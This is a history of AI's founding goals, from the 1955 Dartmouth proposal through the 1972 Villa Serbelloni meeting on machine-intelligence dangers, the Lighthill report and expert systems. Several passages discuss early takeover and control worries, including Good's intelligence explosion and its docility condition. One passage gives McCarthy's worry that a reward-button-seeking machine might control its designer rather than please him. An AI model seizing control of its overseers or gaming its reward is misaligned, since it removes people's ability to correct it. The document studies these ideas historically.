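# AI Safety Research and the Founding Goals of Artificial Intelligence

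## What the founders of AI set out to build

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of making machines do what takes intelligence in people. The name dates from 1955, when four American researchers used it in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They wanted to find out how to make machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. AI safety research, work intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, became a separate field decades later. People who work on AI now disagree about whether the field still pursues its founding goals and whether it should.

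### The 1955 proposal

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had the idea for the workshop. Three others signed the proposal with him: Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM and had helped design its 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten people for two months in the summer of 1956. It put the cost at $13,500, mostly for salaries, travel and rent, although the items in its budget add up to $13,000.

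Their plan rested on a conjecture: that learning, and every other feature of intelligence, could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They gave no argument for this. Nor did they define intelligence, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, points out. They did expect quick results, and thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of their four goals in a single summer. They divided the work into seven problems:

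1. *Automatic computers.* The computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the four thought it a greater obstacle that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. *Language.* Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules, so they wanted to program a computer to use a language.
3. *Neuron nets.* They asked how to arrange a set of idealised nerve cells so that it forms concepts.
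4. *The size of a calculation.* A machine that can check answers can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in turn, but this is wasteful, and they wanted a theory that would measure how efficient a calculation is.
5. *Self-improvement.* They expected a truly intelligent machine to work on improving itself, and wanted to study ways of bringing this about.
6. *Abstractions.* They wanted to sort abstractions into kinds and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
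7. *Randomness and creativity.* Creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

Self-improvement takes up only three sentences of the proposal, and none of them describes how to achieve it. It differs from the other goals in that success would speed up progress on all the rest. McCarthy (1960) made the requirement more exact in *Programs with Common Sense*. He wrote that a system that was to develop human-level intelligence must be able to improve nearly every aspect of its behaviour, and that "the improving mechanism should be improvable" too. He contrasted this with the best learning program of the time, which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM to play checkers. Samuel's program adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position and stored positions from which it had lost. It could not discover a new strategic principle,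 because Samuel had fixed in advance the kinds of change it could make.

Minsky returned to the subject in 1966, in a passage that Scientific American later reprinted in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise improvements. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once that changed, and he left open whether people could keep control of the resulting machines. AI companies are now seriously pursuing self-improving AI.

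Minsky's doubt about control does not appear in the 1955 proposal. Neither the joint text nor the four personal research plans attached to it mention danger to people. Shannon used the word "hostile" only to describe an environment, and he wanted to begin with simple brain models in surroundings that were merely indifferent to them. Rochester wrote of "chaos", meaning the behaviour of a calculator that runs a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps. He thought such a machine would soon halt, ending the experiment. Shannon's wish to study reliable computing with unreliable parts is the closest thing to a safety problem in these plans, but it concerns faulty components and leaves out what a machine in perfect working order might do. Other people were thinking about that, including the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who all gave early warnings.

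### The summer of 1956

The foundation gave about half of what the four had asked for. Robert Morison, the director who handled the request, called it "a modest gamble" on a field that he and his colleagues still found hard to grasp. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the workshop from participants' notes, mainly those of Ray Solomonoff, who was then working on how machines could learn to predict. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of it, and between three and eight people came to a typical session. In August McCarthy asked the others about taking on chess as a common project. Minsky was "very much against" it, several others were lukewarm, and the group never agreed on a project.

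The most advanced work at the workshop came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were not among its organisers. They brought the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in symbolic logic by breaking a theorem down into simpler subgoals. Moews and Shrager (2026) report in *Executable Archaeology* that it was not yet fully running on any machine. Its inventors had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, children and some graduate students acting out its parts. When Moews ran this early version on a computer seventy years later, probably for the first time, it went into an endless loop until he repaired the routine that substitutes expressions for variables. A later version produced its first machine proof in August 1956 and went on to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand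 Russell. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had begun this work before the workshop, so little of the credit belongs to it.

In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the workshop had produced "no real joint work" and no report, and that people had mostly continued their earlier work. He was writing from memory, and his figure for the sum requested, $15,000, does not match the proposal, but the notes from 1956 support his main point. He could name a few direct results, including list processing, which he took from Newell, Shaw and Simon and built into Lisp. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" mattered more. Shannon had wanted a modest title, without any hint of machine intelligence, for a book that he and McCarthy were editing, and McCarthy had found many of the submissions pedestrian. For the workshop, he chose a name that stated the long-term goal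 outright, and most of the field eventually accepted it.

A definition often quoted with the proposal describes the problem of artificial intelligence as getting machines to act "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It comes from a mailing list of interested people that circulated after the summer workshop. Its standard differs from that of the 1955 conjecture because it requires only the right behaviour, not a description of how intelligence works.

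### Turing's game and the child machine

The best-known earlier paper on the subject, Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), had also used behaviour as the standard. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

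Turing guessed that a machine would need at most a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could fill that storage in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause and choose the next change accordingly.

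Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. Turing defined these without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. The method now called reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, works on the same principle. Turing noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving the machine orders.

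Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it would do. He listed this as a feature of learning machines and did not treat it as a hazard. Under the Dartmouth proposal's conjecture, people first describe intelligence and then build it, whereas Turing's teacher could succeed without ever having the description.

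### Understanding intelligence and building it

The founders wanted to build more capable machines and to develop a framework for understanding human intelligence, and they mostly pursued these aims together. Newell, Shaw and Simon offered the Logic Theorist both as a program that proved theorems and as a model of how people solve problems, and they studied human subjects to refine it. In Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, the philosopher James Moor attributes both aims to the whole group.

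McCarthy gave the clearest statement of the two aims in 1974, in a draft article for general readers. He wrote that the ultimate scientific goal of AI was to understand completely how intellectual problems are solved, and the ultimate practical goal was a program "with all the intellectual capabilities of a human and more, if possible". He thought neither was near and would not estimate a date, because both needed conceptual breakthroughs. In the meantime, work on each goal helped the other. When a program failed at a task, researchers learned which mechanisms they did not yet understand.

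McCarthy added that such a program, given a body to match and goals like a person's, would become the robot familiar from novels and films, and that building one "would not necessarily be a good thing to do". Later in the draft, he explained that human motives came out of our evolution from lower animals, and he saw no advantage in copying them. He preferred to leave intelligent programs inside computers, where they could answer questions. He was aware of the fear that machines might come to want to conquer the world, and he suggested that a very intelligent program should first work out the consequences of different policies for how it is used. But he thought it was too early to decide anything, and he compared planning for such machines in 1974 to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits.

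So at least one of the founders wanted a machine with all of human intellect but no human drives. Later writers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two in practice.

### The vocabulary of the later debate

The founders talked of "thinking machines" and later of human-level AI, meaning a program that can do whatever a person's mind can do. Since the 2000s, the usual name for this aim has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent at most mental tasks rather than just one, as a chess program is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, one of its co-authors, coined it independently in 2001.

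Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile to a single threshold. They would test a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare it on each with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Language, abstraction and problem solving fit easily into this scheme, but self-improvement is not a separate faculty, so a system could presumably do well on all ten without meeting the fourth founding goal.

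Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. McCarthy thought in 1974 that human-level AI would easily lead to superintelligence, because engineers could make a human-level machine much smarter by giving it more speed and memory.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Minsky's 1955 research plan for Dartmouth already describes such a system, a machine that learns "goal-seeking" behaviour by trial and error, builds an internal model of its surroundings, and tries out solutions in the model before it acts. A program that only answers questions, the kind McCarthy preferred, need not be an agent in this sense.

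Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. It is usually contrasted with AI safety research, which has broader and narrower definitions. The "Safety Conception" discussed in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits the term to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to the neighbouring field of security. The same paper attributes much of the term's prominence to the fear of rare but irreversible disasters, and some researchers use "AI safety" mainly for work on those. The choice of definition affects any history of the subject, because much ordinary engineering counts as safety research under the broad definition, while very little work before the 2000s does under the narrow one.

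Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. Capability research works on the first and alignment on the second. The two kinds of research can compete for time as well as money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, they replace each generation of AI systems sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time to use it.

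### Three meanings of drift

The claim that AI has drifted from its founding goals may mean that the field changed its aim. If so, its leading researchers would have stopped trying to build a machine with general intelligence, or to understand intelligence, and would say so. They might want to make useful products instead, or they might have concluded that nobody should build such a machine.

It may also mean that the field kept its aim but changed its methods. Brooks holds a view like this. He writes that researchers worked for decades on games, logic and simulated worlds of toy blocks because, with the tools they had, they could make progress there on problems that mattered for human-level intelligence, and that "general intelligence has always been the goal". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the advances of the past decade "do not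 align well with the 1956 Dartmouth AI program". Those advances came largely from deep neural networks, which learn from data through many layers of simple connected units. As a remark about method, this is fair to the logic-based programs that most of the participants favoured in 1956, but less fair to the 1955 proposal, which lists neuron nets as its third problem.

People may also have kept professing the aim while they worked on something else. This is the hardest kind of drift to establish, because the same facts can fit a change of methods. A researcher who spends a career on chess programs and speaks of general intelligence at conferences may see chess as a sensible step toward a distant goal, or may have given up the goal without saying so. Brooks's assurance that his colleagues always wanted general intelligence is good evidence of what they hoped for, but the evidence for what they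 were building is how they spent their time and money, and whether the narrow work ever contributed to anything more general.

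## The 1972 meeting on the dangers of machine intelligence

Warnings about thinking machines are older than the name "artificial intelligence". Turing gave one in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes his conclusion that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". Turing credited the idea to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

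### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), explained how people might lose control of machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener thought the programmers had already lost complete control of these programs. A fast machine might also finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing, so criticism would come too late.

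Wiener gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they must be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is the one they "really desire". This problem is now called alignment. He did not expect more intelligent machines to be easier to control. He wrote that slaveholders had wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that nobody can be completely both.

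Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by the programmer's rules.

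This is a fair answer to Wiener's comparison with slaves, who have wills of their own, but it does not answer the example of the bottle factory, where the machine causes harm by doing exactly what its owner specified. Samuel's own program was also an awkward case for him. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie (1973) noted that it had learned to play far better than Samuel, and that this had helped discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener's work sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

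### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known early argument about machines that improve on themselves comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. As quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, it has these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
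2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

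The definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine, but Good thought it more likely than not that someone would before the end of the twentieth century. An explosion requires a further assumption, because a machine that designs better than any person might still produce only small improvements or soon reach a limit. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already allowed that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, but bet against it. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

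The docility condition determines whether people keep control after the explosion, not whether the explosion happens, and Good did not show that the machine would meet it. His wording also relies on the machine to explain how people can control it, so they would have to trust the explanation before they had any control. In earlier papers he had suggested other safeguards. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He did not explain how to give a machine an aim and ensure that the machine kept it.

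Good still wanted the machine built soon, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on its early construction. In an extract from his work on Good, published by Gizmodo, James Barrat points out that people who quote the argument nearly always leave out both this sentence and the condition about docility. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) goes further than that condition and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine.

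### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Michie directed the department of machine intelligence, another name for AI, at the University of Edinburgh. He had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. In 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation, which had also paid for the Dartmouth workshop, to support a meeting on the social responsibility of machine intelligence researchers. The foundation held it at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Rosamund Powell's *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in New York and London.

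Ten men took part: Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he had been at Stanford since 1962.) Balfour was the only one without a background in machine intelligence, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the participants' wives. Green's outline of the discussion leaves her out, so her contribution is unknown. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

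Michie's reading list included Good's 1965 paper and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who was critical of his colleagues. It also included two technical papers that do not mention social consequences. The group discussed a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh but did not attend the meeting. Gregory argued that some consequences of intelligent machines, such as those of a machine judge, raised moral questions that nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

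Michie gave each participant the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would reach roughly the intelligence of an adult human and when the research would bring significant benefits to industry, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, waste away or stay much the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines.

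Michie put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and published some of the results in *Nature* in February 1973. Most expected human culture to gain from machine intelligence. About half of those who answered the question on a machine takeover called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered that question or how he had chosen the 67, and he warned that the results were only samples of subjective opinion.

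According to Green's outline, the risks that the group discussed at the villa were:

- a loss of freedom, as people hand over decisions to machines;
- a loss of control, because people cannot understand complex systems;
- automatic networks that run cities and disregard human values;
- computer aids for "political megalomaniacs";
- "democratic tyranny", through better ways of watching, persuading and coercing people;
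- "cut-throat" competition between countries in machine intelligence.

Two of these entries concern systems that are not meant to do harm, and Michie discussed both in *Nature*. He described computer networks that would run a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Much of this would come from ordinary computing, but he expected the networks eventually to make their own plans and decisions. City dwellers might then depend on systems that no one fully understood or controlled. This could happen even if the machines were no more intelligent than people and had no desires.

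The group proposed technical remedies for such systems: procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. To keep computers from helping tyrants, they considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases. Green also recorded the idea that machine intelligence might help check new policies. The group disagreed about whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies". They also listed benefits, including help for artists and composers, better education, and a great contribution to science.

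The joint conclusion they signed was much more cautious. They acknowledged that computer science and automation were having increasingly important social consequences. But they advised waiting until machine intelligence had been "developed to any significant degree", and did not commit anyone to further work.

### Why they put off action

Powell argues that it was disingenuous to say that 1972 was too early. She thinks the participants feared for their funding and trusted their own research to solve the problems it caused. The evidence about funding relates mainly to Michie. His April 1971 plan for the meeting covered only threats: lost jobs, damage to people's image of their own minds, and military dangers. By the time the group met, the meeting's title no longer included the word "responsibility" and its scope had widened to include benefits. A government-backed review by the mathematician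 James Lighthill was then about to recommend moving British funding from robots to applied work.

Lighthill's review may well explain why Michie wanted to talk about benefits too. It does not explain the delay, because Michie, who had the most to lose from the review, was the participant most eager to continue. After the meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of the research, although Balfour told him that the others showed "rather little support". He then tried to arrange further meetings on the Greek island of Spetses for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. Most of the others worked outside Britain, where Lighthill's review did not directly threaten their grants. For the wider group, Powell points to a general decline in government support for basic research, and she acknowledges that more work is needed to establish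 how money and conviction affected each participant.

Powell attributes the phrase "too early to speculate" to McCarthy. It comes from a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who writes on the same page that he refused to attend the meeting, a claim Powell corrects. The speech McCarthy planned for the meeting is better evidence of his views, and in it he speculates freely. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. He doubted that machines would want freedom or power, because someone would have to program those desires into them deliberately. He wanted to put off policy because he expected that people would be able to ask the machine about the consequences, and would know much more about them themselves, by the time they understood intelligence well enough to build it.

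I see no sign that McCarthy was insincere.

He made the same case in his 1974 draft. The argument is weak because it assumes that people will understand intelligence before they build it. McCarthy recommended that route and thought it the most likely to succeed, but he knew that a system might instead improve itself in ways that no human understands. He warned that this might be dangerous without precautions. If a machine's program led it to seek presses of a reward button, controlling its designer might be easier than pleasing him. He considered the efforts of the time too primitive to do harm. As Powell notes, neural networks later largely replaced the symbolic methods that the group had in mind. People train these networks without first working out how they will solve a problem, so they may build an intelligent machine before they have the understanding that McCarthy was waiting for. His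 plan to ask the machine for advice has the same problem as Good's condition, because it works only if the machine answers honestly.

The founders' generation had therefore seen the main dangers by the early 1970s, and some had named topics for research. They did not set up a research programme on these topics with its own staff and funding. Michie's proposed study came closest to one. He later asked historians and politicians for help, and planned a course at Edinburgh that would cover the social aspects of AI.

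### Weizenbaum's criticism

Weizenbaum wanted more than further study. In the article on Michie's reading list, he had complained that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect the public. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he called AI researchers the "artificial intelligentsia" and condemned them for failing to question their effect on humanity. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) said the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Another review, RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, adds that Weizenbaum thought some kinds of research ought not to be done.

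The records from Villa Serbelloni show that Weizenbaum's accusation was partly unfair, since several leading researchers had questioned the effects of their work four years earlier. But he wanted researchers to give up some of that work, and they had not agreed to do so.

McCarthy wrote a hostile review. He took one of the book's main claims to be that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and he suggested that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called the suggestion "bizarre and absurd" and replied that his main point, if he had one, was that no single view of the world, whether scientific, religious or political, was enough to understand it. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, praised McCarthy's review but sent him a list of the book's good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers wrote that "harsh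 and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured some important concerns. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), McCarthy wrote that he had already commented on Weizenbaum's views "at more than sufficient length".

Michie objected to the book because he believed that reason, knowledge and technology were "on balance, forces for good", and he accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". Yet, as Powell points out, both men worried about programs that nobody could understand and expected much of the harm to come from side effects. Michie wanted to keep building intelligent machines and to audit them, while Weizenbaum thought that researchers should leave some of them unbuilt.

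## The turn to specialised programs and the founders' complaints

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluid flow, was reviewing AI when Michie's group met at Villa Serbelloni. The Science Research Council, Britain's main source of grants for university science, had asked him for an outsider's opinion. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) gave the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and of talking and writing to researchers. The council published the paper with comments from Michie and three others as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

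Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motives. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people with machines in particular industrial or military jobs. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the building of robots, was meant to connect the other two and included most of the work on general problem solving. He found A and C worthwhile and B a failure. Attempts to build robots with common sense and hand-eye coordination had disappointed him entirely, and chess programs played no better than human amateurs. He expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. The British government relied on his review when it ended support for AI at most of the country's universities.

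McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that these categories had no place for AI as he understood it, the study of problem solving in its own right, apart from any application and from how brains do it. But he also thought AI researchers too often reported that they had got a computer to do something new without identifying the mechanism behind it.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possibilities to search grows so fast that a general method soon becomes useless. For example, a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles in a three-by-three frame has 181,440 reachable arrangements. With 15 tiles in a four-by-four frame it has about 10 trillion, and with 24 tiles in a five-by-five frame about 7.8 × 10²⁴. Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematician Jack Schwartz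 thought a brute-force search of even the 15-tile puzzle completely infeasible. But in 1996 Richard Korf of the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-author published the shortest solutions to a set of random 24-tile puzzles. Their program estimated more accurately how far each arrangement was from the goal, so it could ignore most of them. Such an estimate works only for the puzzle it was made for. Many researchers got around the explosion in the same way, by giving a program knowledge about one kind of problem.

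### How an expert system works

Expert systems relied on such knowledge more than any earlier programs. An expert system stores what a specialist knows as a set of if-then rules and applies them to a case. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others began building at Stanford in the early 1970s, advised doctors on infections. PROSPECTOR, built at the research institute SRI, advised geologists on where to find minerals. In plain English, three of their rules are:

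1. *MYCIN, rule 36.* If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.
2. *PROSPECTOR, rule 22.* If the rocks have crystal-shaped cavities, sulphides may be present.
3. *PROSPECTOR, rule 3.* If the mineral barite lies over sulphides, there may be a massive sulphide deposit.

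MYCIN started from a possible conclusion and worked backwards. To find out whether the organism was bacteroides, it searched for rules that ended in that conclusion, found rule 36, and prompted the doctor for the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen. If the doctor asked why the shape was needed, the program could answer with the conclusion it was testing.

The two PROSPECTOR rules form a chain. When a geologist reports crystal-shaped cavities, rule 22 makes sulphides more probable. If there is also barite on top, rule 3 makes a deposit more probable. Geological experts gave each rule two numbers, one to multiply the odds by if the premise is true and another if it is false. If the odds on sulphides start at 1 to 10 and the first number is 20, finding the cavities raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

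MYCIN began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. In one evaluation, most physicians on the panel rated 70 per cent of its recommended therapies acceptable. Its developers noted that Stanford's own faculty generally agreed with one another less than 75 per cent of the time on the same criteria. XCON, which checked and completed customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, was more successful commercially. By 1989 the company had about 17,500 rules in XCON and related systems, and estimated that the systems saved more than $40 million a year.

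The program that applied MYCIN's rules was separate from the rules. William van Melle removed the medical knowledge and called what was left EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Others added rules for tax planning and for analysing mechanical structures. The reasoning method was therefore general, but someone had to write down the knowledge for each new subject before it could be used.

These programs could lack very basic knowledge because nobody had written it down. McCarthy reportedly gave MYCIN the case of a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and the program accepted it. Researchers called such systems brittle because they could fail outside their speciality without any sign that something was wrong. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to supply the missing common sense by hand. He first thought a couple of million general facts would be enough for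 a program to read an encyclopedia and go on learning by itself, but he later raised his estimate to 200 million. By about 2009 Cyc had more than five million, and it still failed at some reasoning that people find easy.

### Smaller goals

By the mid-1980s, governments and companies expected far more of AI than it could deliver, partly because researchers had promised too much. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a coming "AI Winter". Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, cut its spending on basic AI and a related computing programme from $47 million to $31 million. Schwartz, who ran the office responsible for this spending, thought AI had a history of achieving small successes and then failing to reach the broader goals that had seemed possible.

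According to Nilsson, many researchers now chose goals they could reach. They tried to help people with their work rather than replace them, and became content with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, word processors and other large systems. Funding decisions also affected his own work. He had joined the PROSPECTOR team after hearing that DARPA would not continue an earlier SRI project, and Schwartz's office cancelled another of his projects in 1987. His account is good evidence that money influenced what people worked on, though he was not a neutral observer of the cuts.

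Research in machine learning also became narrower. In the early 1980s much of it was about learning to use language, to plan and to perceive. By 1997 the emphasis had moved to improving the accuracy of learning methods, and a public collection of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, made it easy to compare them. Anyone could check a gain of two percentage points on a standard data set, but there was no comparable way to show that a program had brought general intelligence nearer. A young researcher therefore had good reason to work on improving accuracy.

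### What Nilsson, McCarthy and Minsky objected to

Nils Nilsson had worked on AI since the early 1960s, mostly at SRI and Stanford. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he wrote that the field had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one area only. He wanted more work on general programs and thought the field was about to return to them. He still saw value in the specialised programs, because a general program could use them as tools, much as people do. He called such a program "habile". In 1996 he proposed a test case, a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to learn jobs its makers had not foreseen and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming.

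Ten years after *Eye on the Prize*, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". In the passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs pass if they can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The examples on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, hotel cleaner and roofer's helper. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that he later relaxed the test to require only that programs have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not anyone used them for it.

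The test has an advantage over Turing's game because a program cannot pass it by fooling a judge for five minutes. But the fraction alone does not distinguish one system that can learn a thousand jobs from a thousand systems that can each do one. Nilsson saw the difference and argued for systems that people could teach, like new employees. The specialised programs he wanted the field to move beyond would still have counted as progress by his measure.

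McCarthy objected to how people now defined AI. In the abstract of a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998), he wrote that slow progress and pressure for applications had led many to "mistakenly redefine AI". Some of the new definitions ruled out human-level AI because they left people to do parts of the task that a human-level program should do itself. MYCIN could serve as an example, since the doctor decided which facts about the patient mattered and the program reasoned from the answers. McCarthy thought such definitions did the most harm to students. A student who learns that AI means building a good assistant has no reason to work on the part the assistant cannot do.

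The lecture also lists what McCarthy thought was missing, including ways for a program to reason about its own reasoning and to draw conclusions that it may later have to withdraw. A program might conclude from a company's database that Jack Smith does not work there, then withdraw that conclusion when someone adds his name. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a new fact never invalidates an old proof. McCarthy gave the lecture 25 years after Lighthill's report, the time Lighthill had allowed for researchers to abandon category B, and complained that others had abandoned it, although he had not. In a short manifesto in 2005, he again named human-level AI as the field's long-term goal and asked those doing basic research to judge their work by how far it advanced that goal.

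Minsky was blunter, saying in an interview in the late 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". At an MIT symposium covered in Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*, he complained that students were excited by robots that danced or played soccer, when "they're not making them smarter". He thought research had split into specialities such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, and neural networks. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, agreed that things "went wrong in the '80s". He wanted researchers to study what sets people apart from other primates.

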